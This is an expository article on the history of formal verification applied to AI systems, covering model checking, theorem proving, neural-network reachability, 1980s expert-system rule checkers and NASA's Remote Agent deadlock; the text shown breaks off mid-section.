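# Verifying AI systems as programs and as finite-state models, before methods for neural networks

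## What it means to verify a program, a finite-state model or a network

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the analysis covers, including cases nobody has tried. Engineers use it on computer chips, operating systems and flight software, and researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence since the 1980s. For most of that time, they analysed either an actual program, meaning the source code or executable that runs, or a finite-state model, which describes the system as a finite set of states with the allowed moves between them. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) describes past work on verifying AI as analysis of one or the other. Neural networks fitted neither form, and the paper says that, with a few exceptions, there was "no methodology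 for the verification of systems based on neural networks".

The usual alternative to verification is testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit, in a machine at Dijkstra's university, that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that the only hope of demonstrating correctness convincingly was to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure.

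*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The property, also called the specification, is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The answer is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

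### Two processes and a flag

A very short program is enough to show how this works. Two processes (programs running at the same time) share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. The stretch of code that uses it is the critical section. A shared variable, the flag, should keep the processes apart: 0 means that the section is free, 1 that somebody is inside. Each process runs the same text:

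```
repeat forever:
    wait until flag = 0         T: about to test the flag
    flag := 1                   S: about to set the flag
    use the printer             C: in the critical section
    flag := 0                   C: about to leave
```

Ruys (2002) gives a version of this program in *SPIN Beginners' Tutorial* and labels it as incorrect. SPIN is a verification tool that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs. The program looks safe because each process checks before it enters, but we can find the fault by turning the program's text into a graph.

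Each process is at position T, S or C, and the flag has two values, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. For example, (S,T,0) is the state in which process 1 is about to set the flag, process 2 is about to test it, and the flag is 0. The states, the starting state (T,T,0) and the allowed moves make up a transition system. One process moves at a time, in an order that neither controls. The table gives every move out of the 13 states that the processes can reach. The other five, such as (T,T,1), never occur.

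| State | If process 1 moves | If process 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| (T,T,0) | (S,T,0) | (T,S,0) |
| (S,T,0) | (C,T,1) | (S,S,0) |
| (T,S,0) | (S,S,0) | (T,C,1) |
| (S,S,0) | (C,S,1) | (S,C,1) |
| (C,T,1) | (T,T,0) | must wait |
| (T,C,1) | must wait | (T,T,0) |
| (C,S,1) | (T,S,0) | (C,C,1) |
| (S,C,1) | (C,C,1) | (S,T,0) |
| (C,C,1) | (T,C,0) | (C,T,0) |
| (T,C,0) | (S,C,0) | (T,T,0) |
| (C,T,0) | (T,T,0) | (C,S,0) |
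| (S,C,0) | (C,C,1) | (S,T,0) |
| (C,S,0) | (T,S,0) | (C,C,1) |

The program can reach the fault in four moves from the start. Process 1 finds the flag at 0 and passes the test, which gives (S,T,0). Before process 1 can set the flag, process 2 passes the same test, which gives (S,S,0). Process 1 then sets the flag and enters, giving (C,S,1). Process 2 has already passed the test, so it sets the flag again and enters too, giving (C,C,1). An ordering of the moves of several processes is called an interleaving. Gunter (2018), in *CS477 Formal Software Development Methods*, ran Ruys's program through SPIN, which printed the same interleaving with the two processes swapped. A tester could easily miss the fault, because the switch between processes has to fall between two adjacent lines.

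"Never both inside" is a claim about whole runs of the system, and temporal logic is the notation for such claims. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, set out its basic operators. G p, "always p", means that p holds in every state of a run from now on. F p, "eventually p", means that p holds now or in some later state of the run. (SPIN users type [] and <> for the two.) From most states in the table, though, a run can continue in more than one way, so the branching form of the logic puts a letter in front: A for all futures, E for at least one. AG p then means that p holds in every state that the system can reach. With C1 for "process 1 is in its critical section", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the requirement is

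AG ¬(C1 ∧ C2)

and the state (C,C,1) refutes it. This is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually does, for instance AG (T1 ⇒ AF C1), "whenever process 1 is waiting to enter, it inevitably gets in". The flag program fails that one too. Process 2 can go round from (T,T,0) through (T,S,0) and (T,C,1) for ever while process 1 never gets a turn, so here the counterexample is an endless loop.

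### Searching the states, or proving an invariant

Model checking automates the work done by hand in the table. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France invented it independently in the early 1980s. In its simplest form, a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every allowed move, remembers the states it has seen, and stops when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. On the flag program, a search outward from the initial state reaches (C,C,1) as its ninth state.

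The program can be repaired by merging the test and the setting of the flag into one indivisible step, which most processors provide as a special instruction. This removes position S and leaves only three reachable states: (T,T,0), (C,T,1) and (T,C,1). None has both processes inside, so checking these three states proves that the repaired program is safe in all of its infinitely many possible runs, which no number of tests could do.

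Theorem proving instead uses a logical proof that a computer checks line by line. For the repaired program, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every move. One such invariant is that the number of processes inside equals the flag. At the start both are 0. A process can enter only when the flag is 0, which means no process is inside, and after it enters both are 1. When it leaves, both return to 0. The flag is never more than 1, so there is never more than one process inside. This argument holds for any number of processes, whereas the plain search has to start again for each number.

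However, someone has to find the invariant. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur considered theorem provers suitable only for small designs and expert users, and preferred model checking because it runs without help. That view was fair around 2000 but no longer holds in the same way. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI coding agent whose work was checked automatically proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a library for proofs about concurrent programs, without expert intervention.

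### State explosion and abstraction

Searching is difficult because there can be so many states. With n processes, the original flag program has up to 2 × 3^n states, so twelve processes can produce more than a million. Clarke and colleagues consider about a million manageable for a checker that stores each state separately. Adding a single 32-bit variable multiplies the count by more than four billion. This exponential growth is called the state explosion, and much of the research on model checking since the 1980s has been aimed at limiting it.

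One remedy is to represent whole sets of states as formulas. C1 ∧ C2 stands for every state with both processes inside, whatever the values of the other variables. A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a graph in which each node tests one yes-or-no variable and every path ends in 1 (the state is in the set) or 0 (it is not). The diagram for C1 ∧ C2 needs only two test nodes. Identical parts of the graph are stored only once, and if the variables always come in the same order, each set has exactly one diagram. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) uses this property to make comparing two formulas easy. A checker can combine the diagram for a set of states with a diagram for the allowed moves to get all the next states in one operation. Researchers used this method to check systems with more than 10^20 states, and later 10^120. However,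 the diagram for the middle output bit of a multiplier grows exponentially under every ordering of the variables, so circuits like Dijkstra's remain a hard case.

The other main remedy is abstraction, which replaces the system with a simpler one. Suppose that each process in the repaired program also updates a 32-bit page counter while it is inside. The flag never depends on the counter, so dropping the counter loses nothing. Clarke and colleagues give the conditions under which abstraction is safe. The abstract system must start where the real one starts, have a counterpart for every move the real one can make, and agree with it on the facts the property mentions. Any "for all futures" property that holds for the abstract system then holds for the real one.

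The converse is false. Dropping the flag from the repaired program leaves only the positions of the processes. The abstract system then lets either process enter at any time, and a search finds the path from (T,T) to (C,T) to (C,C). The real program cannot make the second move, because the flag is already 1. A violation that exists only in the abstraction is called a spurious counterexample. Many tools check for this by replaying the counterexample on the real system. If the real system cannot follow it, they restore some detail, in this case the flag, and search again.

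A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it never reports a violation that the real system cannot produce and, given enough time, always reaches an answer. Checking the repaired program without its flag is sound but incomplete. Searching the original program to a depth of three moves and then calling it safe would be unsound, because the fault is at the fourth. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that it is mathematically impossible for a tool to decide correctness for every program, so each tool must give up full automation, handle only some programs, or accept incompleteness. Model checking of a finite-state model is automatic, sound and complete, but only with respect to the model.

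### What a result about a model or about code covers

That last condition matters because the table above relies on an assumption missing from the program text, that each process sees a new flag value as soon as the other writes it. Real processors can behave differently. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses a model of a RISC-V computer in which one core may read an old value from memory after another core has written a new one. Ruys's tutorial repairs the flag program using only ordinary reads and writes, with a separate flag for each process, and the repair is correct if every write takes effect immediately. On hardware like the RISC-V model, unless the programmer adds instructions that force the order of reads and writes, each process can read the other's flag before the change arrives. Both then go in and the printer jams, even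 though the proof about the model is correct.

A result about a model holds for the real system only if the model is faithful. Clarke and colleagues ask for a checkable relation between the two that ensures every property verified on the model also holds for the system. Such models are fairly easy to generate for hardware designs and much harder to generate for software. In Pecheur's account of the work at NASA, people spent most of their time translating code into the checker's language and then removing detail until the search became feasible, rather than running the checker. Both steps required someone who understood the software and the tool. In return, engineers can check a model long before the code exists, and the search explores every interleaving in the model.

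A proof about the program itself needs no hand-made model and covers the details that a modeller would leave out. The standard measure of what such proofs had achieved by 2017 is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of the system with unlimited access to the machine). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. They reported 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years of work, though Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the C code that the proof covers at 7,500 lines.

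So a proof about code also relies on a model, in this case of the C language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on a model of the processor instead. They verified the compiled bytes of xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, so their proof does not require trusting the compiler. With extensive use of AI agents, they went from the initial idea to 1.6 million lines of machine-checked proof in 102 days. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because their theorem covers safety but not liveness, while the seL4 proof also shows that every call to the kernel returns. Still, the comparison suggests that effort, long the main objection to proofs about real code, is becoming a weaker one. Even with better tools, a proof depends on its specification, and Klein and colleagues concede that their seL4 proof cannot guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

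### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network consists of layers of units called neurons. Signals pass through the layers in one direction, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input. A neuron multiplies each input by a number (its weight), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Lomuscio and Maganti studied networks that use the activation function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A whole layer computes f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. The numbers in W and b come from training rather than from a programmer.

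For example, a neuron might have weights 1 and −1 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the output is 1.5. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is −0.5, and the output is 0.

Verifying a network also requires a specification. The simplest kind concerns reachability, which is whether any input in a given set I makes the network produce an output in another given set O. If O contains the outputs that would be dangerous, a proof that no input in I produces an output in O is a proof of safety. Suppose both inputs of the neuron above range from 0 to 1, and we want to know whether it can ever output 2. The sum is largest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, which gives 1.5, so none of the infinitely many possible inputs can produce 2. Lomuscio and Maganti asked the same question about whole networks, where one line of arithmetic is no longer enough, and used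 optimisation software to answer it.

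## Checking the rules of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules collected from specialists. The rules make up its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions hold and draws their conclusions. ONCOCIN, for example, advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. Its Rule 75, which covers the drugs in two chemotherapies, applies when the patient is starting the first cycle after an aborted cycle and the blood counts do not warrant a lower dose. The rule then sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous dose.

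ONCOCIN's builders stored each rule as a short LISP expression, with separate parts for the context (such as the drug), the conditions and the conclusion. Every function that could appear in a condition came with a description of when it succeeds. Another program could therefore read the rules and work out which facts would make each one apply, without running ONCOCIN. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that did this. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1994) that most people in the field believe this program was the first verification tool for expert systems.

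Until then, builders had mostly run test cases and judged the output. Suwa and colleagues pointed out that, besides the usual limits of testing, it may be impossible to test a new system until its builders have entered most of the rules, while a checker that only reads rules can start much earlier.

### Tabulating every combination of conditions

The ONCOCIN checker first sorts the rules into sets that settle the same question in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy. For each set, it lists the facts that the conditions mention and makes a table with a row for every combination of their values. In each row it enters the rules that apply and what they conclude. It then looks for four kinds of fault:

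- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and conclude different things.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and conclude the same thing.
- **Subsumption:** two rules have the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does.
- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies one.

Here is an invented set of five rules for choosing between a full and a half dose:

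1. If the blood counts are low, give half.
2. If the blood counts are low and the patient has had recent radiation, give half.
3. If the blood counts are normal and there was no recent radiation, give full.
4. If there was no recent radiation and the blood counts are normal, give full.
5. If the blood counts are low and there was no recent radiation, give full.

Two yes/no conditions make four rows, and each row contains one fault.

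| Low counts? | Recent radiation? | Rules that apply | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 (half), 2 (half) | rule 1 subsumes rule 2 |
| yes | no | 1 (half), 5 (full) | conflict |
| no | yes | none | missing rule |
| no | no | 3 (full), 4 (full) | redundancy |

The table does not show how to repair the rules. Deleting rule 1 removes both the subsumption and the conflict, but so does deleting rules 2 and 5. The two repairs lead to different doses for a patient with low counts and no recent radiation, and only an oncologist can choose between them.

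Suwa and colleagues' example has seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules depend on three conditions with two values each, which gives eight combinations. Among these, the checker found one conflict, one redundant pair and two missing rules. It did not count a default rule as conflicting with an ordinary one, because ONCOCIN tries default rules only after all the others have failed. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules that had been given the wrong context.

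Some reports were false alarms. In a later version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1984), the same researchers note that a table of all combinations will include pregnant men and alcoholic infants. As with spurious counterexamples in model checking, the checker reports a problem in a case that never arises. Redundancy can also be harmless, at least until somebody changes one copy of a rule and forgets the other, but it can be a symptom of a worse error. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) point out that a rule may look too broad because its author left out a condition. They therefore call these findings anomalies, meaning signs of probable errors, and leave the diagnosis to the designer.

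### Following chains of rules

The table compares only rules that directly answer the same question, but one rule's conclusion is often another rule's condition. DISPLAN, a care-planning system for the UK health service, had a rule that a lucid patient has no problem with mental state. Two other rules together led to the same conclusion. The first made the assessment of mental state irrelevant if the patient was lucid, and the second inferred from an irrelevant assessment that there was no problem. The direct rule was redundant, although no single rule duplicated it. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, traced the fault to an incomplete revision in which the developers had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without updating all the older rules.

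CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, was a first step beyond table-based checking. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen and colleagues, 1987) lists the problems it looked for, including redundant, conflicting and subsumed rules, unnecessary conditions, and circular chains, in which a conclusion depends on itself. An earlier paper, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), also describes a chart showing which rules depend on which others. Except when looking for circular chains, CHECK mainly compared pairs of rules, so the work grew with the square of the number of rules. A thousand rules make about half a million pairs, which is not many for a computer.

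KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, followed every chain back to the inputs. For each conclusion it computed a label, the list of all minimal sets of input facts that lead to it. Take three more invented rules:

- If the counts are low or there was recent radiation, the bone marrow is weak.
- If the marrow is weak and the patient is over 70, give half.
- If the counts are low and the patient is over 70, give full.

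KB-Reducer starts with rules whose conditions are all inputs, so it handles the marrow rule first. It then substitutes the result into the rule for the half dose:

(low ∨ radiation) ∧ over 70 = (low ∧ over 70) ∨ (radiation ∧ over 70)

The label for "half" therefore contains two sets of facts, {low, over 70} and {radiation, over 70}. The label for "full" also contains {low, over 70}, so a patient over 70 with low counts would get both recommendations. In general, the program reports a contradiction if a set in one label contains or equals a set in the label of an incompatible conclusion.

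The number of sets can make this check intractable. Each input fact can appear in a set as true, appear as false or be absent, so n facts allow up to 3^n sets, or about 850 billion for 25 facts. Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, accepted that the worst case was intractable but found the method practical for fairly complex real knowledge bases. Someone would have to write rules that distinguish all those combinations to reach the worst case. Preece reports that KB-Reducer needed 10 hours of processor time and 35,000 sets to check a knowledge base of 570 rules. He also notes that the original check for redundant rules was wrong because its result depended on the order in which the program computed the labels. Ginsberg later published a corrected procedure. Boeing used an extended version on seven of its systems and found various faults, and none of the seven came near the worst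 case.

Preece's program COVER divided its checks by how much computing time they needed. Its integrity checks tested whether an input or another rule's conclusion could meet each condition, and whether anything used each conclusion. The time for these checks grows in proportion to the number of rules. COVER then compared pairs of rules, and finally checked chains of rules. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths through the chains at about b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. Chains in the systems they examined were short enough to search feasibly. The integrity checks took seconds on every system, but they reported the time for the chain check on DMS1, a Bell Canada system for diagnosing faults, in hours.

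COVER looked for missing rules by trying combinations of facts, small ones before large ones. It combined only facts that already appeared together in a rule or a chain, which took much less work than trying every combination. But if the builders had never connected two facts that belong together, COVER could miss the gap.

*Building the Right System Right* (Preece, 1998) reports how many anomalies COVER found in four real systems. A system's size is the number of rules, frames or similar objects in it.

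| System | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR (NASA, fault diagnosis) | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES (choice of adhesive tape) | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN (UK health service) | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 (Bell Canada, fault diagnosis) | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These figures probably leave out at least some of the harmless reports. Preece and Shinghal describe a false alarm in DMS1, a report of a missing rule for replacing a fuse that had not blown, but the table lists no missing-rule reports for that system. The number of anomalies is striking because the developers had already tested all four systems to their own satisfaction and delivered them to users.

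One of the NASA faults was a single wrong word in a system that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jetpack for astronauts. A rule required the automatic attitude hold to be "off" when it should have said "on". The rule also required the gyros to be on, which is impossible when the attitude hold is off, so it could never apply. COVER could find the mistake because it had a declaration that the two conditions exclude each other. The integrity checks miss this kind of fault because they test each condition separately. Across all the systems, however, Preece and Shinghal judged the integrity checks probably the most useful, since they required few resources and the problems they reported were very likely to be real errors.

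### What a clean rule base proves

A rule base can pass all of these checks and still give dangerous advice. Suppose we repair the five dosing rules so that patients with low blood counts always get a half dose and those with normal counts get a full one. The rules then pass every check. They would also pass if we swapped "full" and "half" throughout, but patients with low counts would then get the full dose and everyone else would get half.

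This happens because the specification is so general. It requires that no case lead to contradictory conclusions and that no case go unanswered. The same generality made the checkers useful because, as Preece points out, they needed no formal statement of what the system was for. Such a statement would have been hard to write for a medical system, since few people could define good medical advice precisely.

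Experiments with planted faults give some idea of how much the checkers caught. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (2001), reviews a study by the company SAIC on two systems for the nuclear power industry. People who had a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as people without one, in 18% less time. With an enhanced version of COVER, they found 59% of the faults. In a less favourable study at the University of Minnesota, a simple checker found only 19 to 38% of the faults, depending on the stage at which the researchers had introduced them, while manual testing found 54 to 92%. But that system had only 41 rules, few enough to test exhaustively, and the checker compared only pairs of rules.

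Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), compared a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool on a 207-rule system for managing satellite batteries. Together, the three tools detected at least 61% of the faults in each faulty version of the system, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. This is good evidence for using checking and testing together.

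Certainty factors, numbers for how strongly a rule supports its conclusion, made rules harder to check. ONCOCIN did not use them, so its facts had definite values and each patient matched at most one row of a table. In EMYCIN, a framework for building expert systems, a rule could add weight to a conclusion without settling it. Two supporting rules with certainties x and y gave a combined certainty of x + y(1 − x). Redundancy could therefore distort the result, and entering a rule of certainty 0.6 twice would raise the certainty to 0.84. Subsumption, however, might be deliberate, since an expert could add a narrower rule to give a little extra weight. Conflict also became a matter of degree, as it is not obvious whether "risk is high (80%)" and "risk is low (90%)" contradict each other or just record mixed evidence. COVER's formal definitions left out certainty factors.

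The tables also grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Twenty yes/no conditions give more than a million rows, the same problem as state explosion in model checking. Sorting the rules by conclusion and context kept ONCOCIN's tables small, and COVER's shortcuts helped with larger systems. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996) raises a more basic objection to completeness checks, which is that most possible combinations may never occur in practice, and experts' answers become speculative when they judge cases outside their experience. If so, a complete table may contain a good deal of guesswork.

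All these results also depend on how the inference engine uses the rules. In DMS1, COVER reported a subsumed rule that caused no error, because the engine tried rules in file order and the builders had put the more specific one first. Many other expert systems relied on such ordering, or used rules as step-by-step commands that changed a shared memory. For these systems, researchers tried methods from ordinary program verification, including theorem proving. Most of the examples Preece lists were toy problems such as tic-tac-toe, and even those took a great deal of effort.

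With every tool, a person had to decide which reports were real errors, and could do so because each rule had a readable meaning. Researchers later tried to recover this advantage for neural networks by extracting rules from trained ones. For one of the gaps in the cytoxan table, the ONCOCIN checker printed a proposed rule in English. The rule applied if the blood counts called for a lower dose, the patient was in the first cycle of chemotherapy, and this was not the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker left the dose blank for the oncologist to fill in.

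## Model checking NASA's Remote Agent, 1997 to 2000

Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1 during two experiments in May 1999. It was the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft. Parts of it were declarative, like the rules of an expert system, but it also ran many tasks at once, and these could interfere with each other as the two processes sharing a printer did. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied model checking to it in 1997, during development, and again in 1999, after it got stuck in flight.

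Ground teams usually control a spacecraft by sending it a detailed list of timed commands. Remote Agent's operators could send goals instead, for example to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and to run the engine 90% of the time. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main parts:

- The planner turned goals into a plan. It searched for a set of tasks that met every constraint in its model of the spacecraft, such as that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it.
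- The executive carried out the plan. It broke tasks down into commands, ran several tasks at once and kept the spacecraft in the state they needed. If a device that should have been on went off, the executive switched it on again.
- Livingstone diagnosed faults. It tracked the commands going to the hardware and worked out what the sensors should show. If they showed something else, it searched for the most likely set of faults.

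Each part of Remote Agent combined a general-purpose reasoning program, called the engine, with a model of the spacecraft. NASA could reuse the engines on later missions and write only new models.

Testing was slow. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the team completed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test machines, which ran in real time. Most tests therefore used simpler simulators and varied a few standard scenarios. The planner might have to make a new plan at any second of a two-day experiment, which Bernard and colleagues count as 172,800 possible starting times. The team could not test them all, so it picked 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests on and around them.

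### From 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela

The 1997 study dealt with the core of the executive, about 3,000 lines of Lisp. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how this core kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task often needs a property of the spacecraft to hold while it runs, such as the camera being on. Before the task switches the camera on, it locks that property in a lock table so no other task can switch the camera off. A separate database records which properties actually hold. If the lock table lists the camera as on and the database lists it as off, the property is broken, and every task that relies on it has to stop. A background process called the daemon compares the two records whenever either changes.

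The group described this machinery in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Promela resembles a programming language. Its processes share variables and send each other messages through channels of limited capacity. SPIN treats each process as a finite-state machine and searches the interleavings of all the processes. The table for the flag program showed such interleavings for two processes.

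The 500-line Promela model kept the operations on the lock table, left out almost everything else, and allowed only a small number of tasks and properties. The group did most of this simplification informally, before anyone had stated what the model should be checked for.

Havelund and colleagues report that the modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking about one week. Pecheur, who worked in the same group, gives 1.5 work-months for the modelling and less than a week for the checking. His 1.5 months may be calendar time, since it is about six weeks. Part of the effort went into reducing early versions of the model that were too large for SPIN.

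### Two properties and five errors

The group then checked two properties. The release property was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. For this they put an assertion, a condition that must be true whenever a run reaches it, at the end of each task. The abort property was that if a locked property breaks, all the tasks that rely on it will stop, either by themselves or because the daemon interrupts them. This is a liveness property, and they wrote it in temporal logic:

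[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)

The formula means that whenever a property is broken, the tasks that depend on it are eventually informed. To check such a formula, SPIN builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it, which here are the runs in which a property breaks and the tasks are never informed. SPIN then searches for a run of the model that the automaton also accepts. If there is none, the formula holds in the model.

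The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds. They led to the discovery of five errors, all of which were also in the Lisp code. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice.

The release error occurred when the daemon interrupted a task that had started to release a lock but had not yet freed it. The task then ended and the lock stayed in place. The programmers had made sure that a task would release its locks even if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the releasing code itself from interruption.

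One of the abort errors matters most for what happened later. The daemon's code, slightly simplified, was this:

```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database; repair any mismatch
    if total = seen:
        wait for an event
    else:
        seen := total
```

Here "total" is the number of changes to the lock table and the database so far, and "seen" is the total that the daemon last recorded. The counters are meant to catch changes that occur while the daemon is comparing the lock table with the database. If the total is higher than the recorded number, the daemon repeats the comparison instead of waiting. SPIN found a run in which this precaution fails. The numbers in the table are invented, but the steps are in the order SPIN reported.

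| Step | What happens | total | seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon compares the two records and finds no mismatch | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The daemon tests whether total = seen, and the answer is yes | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | A locked property breaks, which changes the database and sends a signal to waiting processes | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | The daemon starts to wait | 8 | 7 |

The signal in step 3 wakes only processes that are already waiting, so it has no effect on the daemon. Unless another event occurs, the daemon waits forever, and tasks that need the camera continue without it. The flag program had the same kind of fault.

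The group proposed a similar repair, putting the test and the wait into one critical section that no other process can interrupt. A change then comes either before the test, so the counters differ, or after the daemon has started to wait, so the signal wakes it.

According to the Remote Agent programmers, the study found errors that testing would probably have missed, including one that revealed a major design flaw. That was a good result for three months of work. But the study was a trial of the method, and NASA still relied on testing to approve Remote Agent for flight.

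### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. California time on 17 May 1999. The mission's managers could disable it completely with a single command, but for most of a day they did not need to. During that time, Remote Agent planned its tasks, took pictures of asteroids for navigation, handled a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, and started the ion engine.

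At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The executive was stuck, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads (parallel strands of the same program) in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. A missing critical section made this possible, but only if one thread acted at a particular moment. Nayak and colleagues write that the same race between the two threads had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. Havelund and colleagues add that more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced it either. More hours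 might not have helped much, because testers could not control the order in which the threads ran, which depended on the operating system and on whatever else was running.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. They thought it hadn't been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. They let the uncorrected program run a new six-hour scenario on the spacecraft on Friday, which met the remaining objectives. During that run, a message between the spacecraft's ordinary software and Remote Agent was lost, so Remote Agent had incorrect information about the engine's state, but this caused no harm. The team had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had left the problem outside the scope of the experiment.

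### A weekend with the source code

The model-checking group at Ames had offered to help as soon as they heard of the failure. On Friday they received the source code and a challenge to see how long formal methods would take to find the fault. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* gives the code's length as 10,000 lines of Lisp. The group decided to finish over the weekend, because the Remote Agent team would be back on Monday and might reveal clues about the fault. They knew only that the failure involved some exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process.

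They split into two teams. The first read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them on without saying where the fault might be. The second team spent most of its time trying to understand these lines, then wrote a small model in Java and checked it. On Sunday morning the model checker reported the deadlock that had happened in flight. Havelund and colleagues write that extracting the model took about two hours, while Pecheur gives three hours for writing the two-page Java program. Neither figure includes the time spent reading the Lisp.

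The faulty code had this form:

```
repeat forever:
    if count = number of A events so far:
        wait for an A event
    count := number of A events so far
    send a B event
```

The other thread sends A events only after it has received a B event. Suppose an A event arrives after the first thread has found no new events but before it starts to wait. The first thread misses the event and waits for another one. The other thread waits for a B event, which the first will never send.

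This is the daemon's error from 1997 in a different part of the executive. The earlier study could not have caught it, because the programmers wrote that part after the study ended. An error found by model checking in 1997 had, in almost the same form, got through all the testing and stopped a spacecraft's controller, which is strong evidence that the errors found that year were not just theoretical.

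The weekend is weaker evidence that model checking is a good way to search unfamiliar code. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search, and the model checker then confirmed their suspicion. This was still useful, because someone reading the code who suspects a timing error can easily be wrong, and the checker produced a specific sequence of steps that led to the deadlock.

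### Java PathFinder

After 12 person-weeks of modelling in 1997, the group concluded that translation by hand was the main obstacle. They then spent eight months developing Java PathFinder, which translates Java into Promela so that SPIN can check the result. It handled a large part of the language, including objects created at run time, threads, and the locks that keep threads from interfering with each other. SPIN could then look for deadlocks without further instructions, and users could add their own assertions and temporal formulas.

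The group chose Java because it was a modern language with built-in threads, and because they doubted that Lisp had much of a future at NASA. The flight error was in Lisp code, so they had to translate that code by hand, using Java only as a convenient language for the model. They were able to use the translator as intended on other programs: a 1,500-line game server, a file-transfer protocol for satellites and a data-transmission protocol for the space shuttle's ground control.

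The translator did not last long, because Promela had no good equivalent for much of what Java programs do. The translator's successor, also called Java PathFinder, ran compiled Java programs directly on its own virtual machine. Researchers later used it to check agent programs. Lowry reports that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002.

### Replacing a counter with a yes or no

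Translation alone is not enough, since a faithful translation of a real program usually has far too many states to search. The executive's event counters, for example, go up by one with every event and never come down, so the program has no finite set of states.

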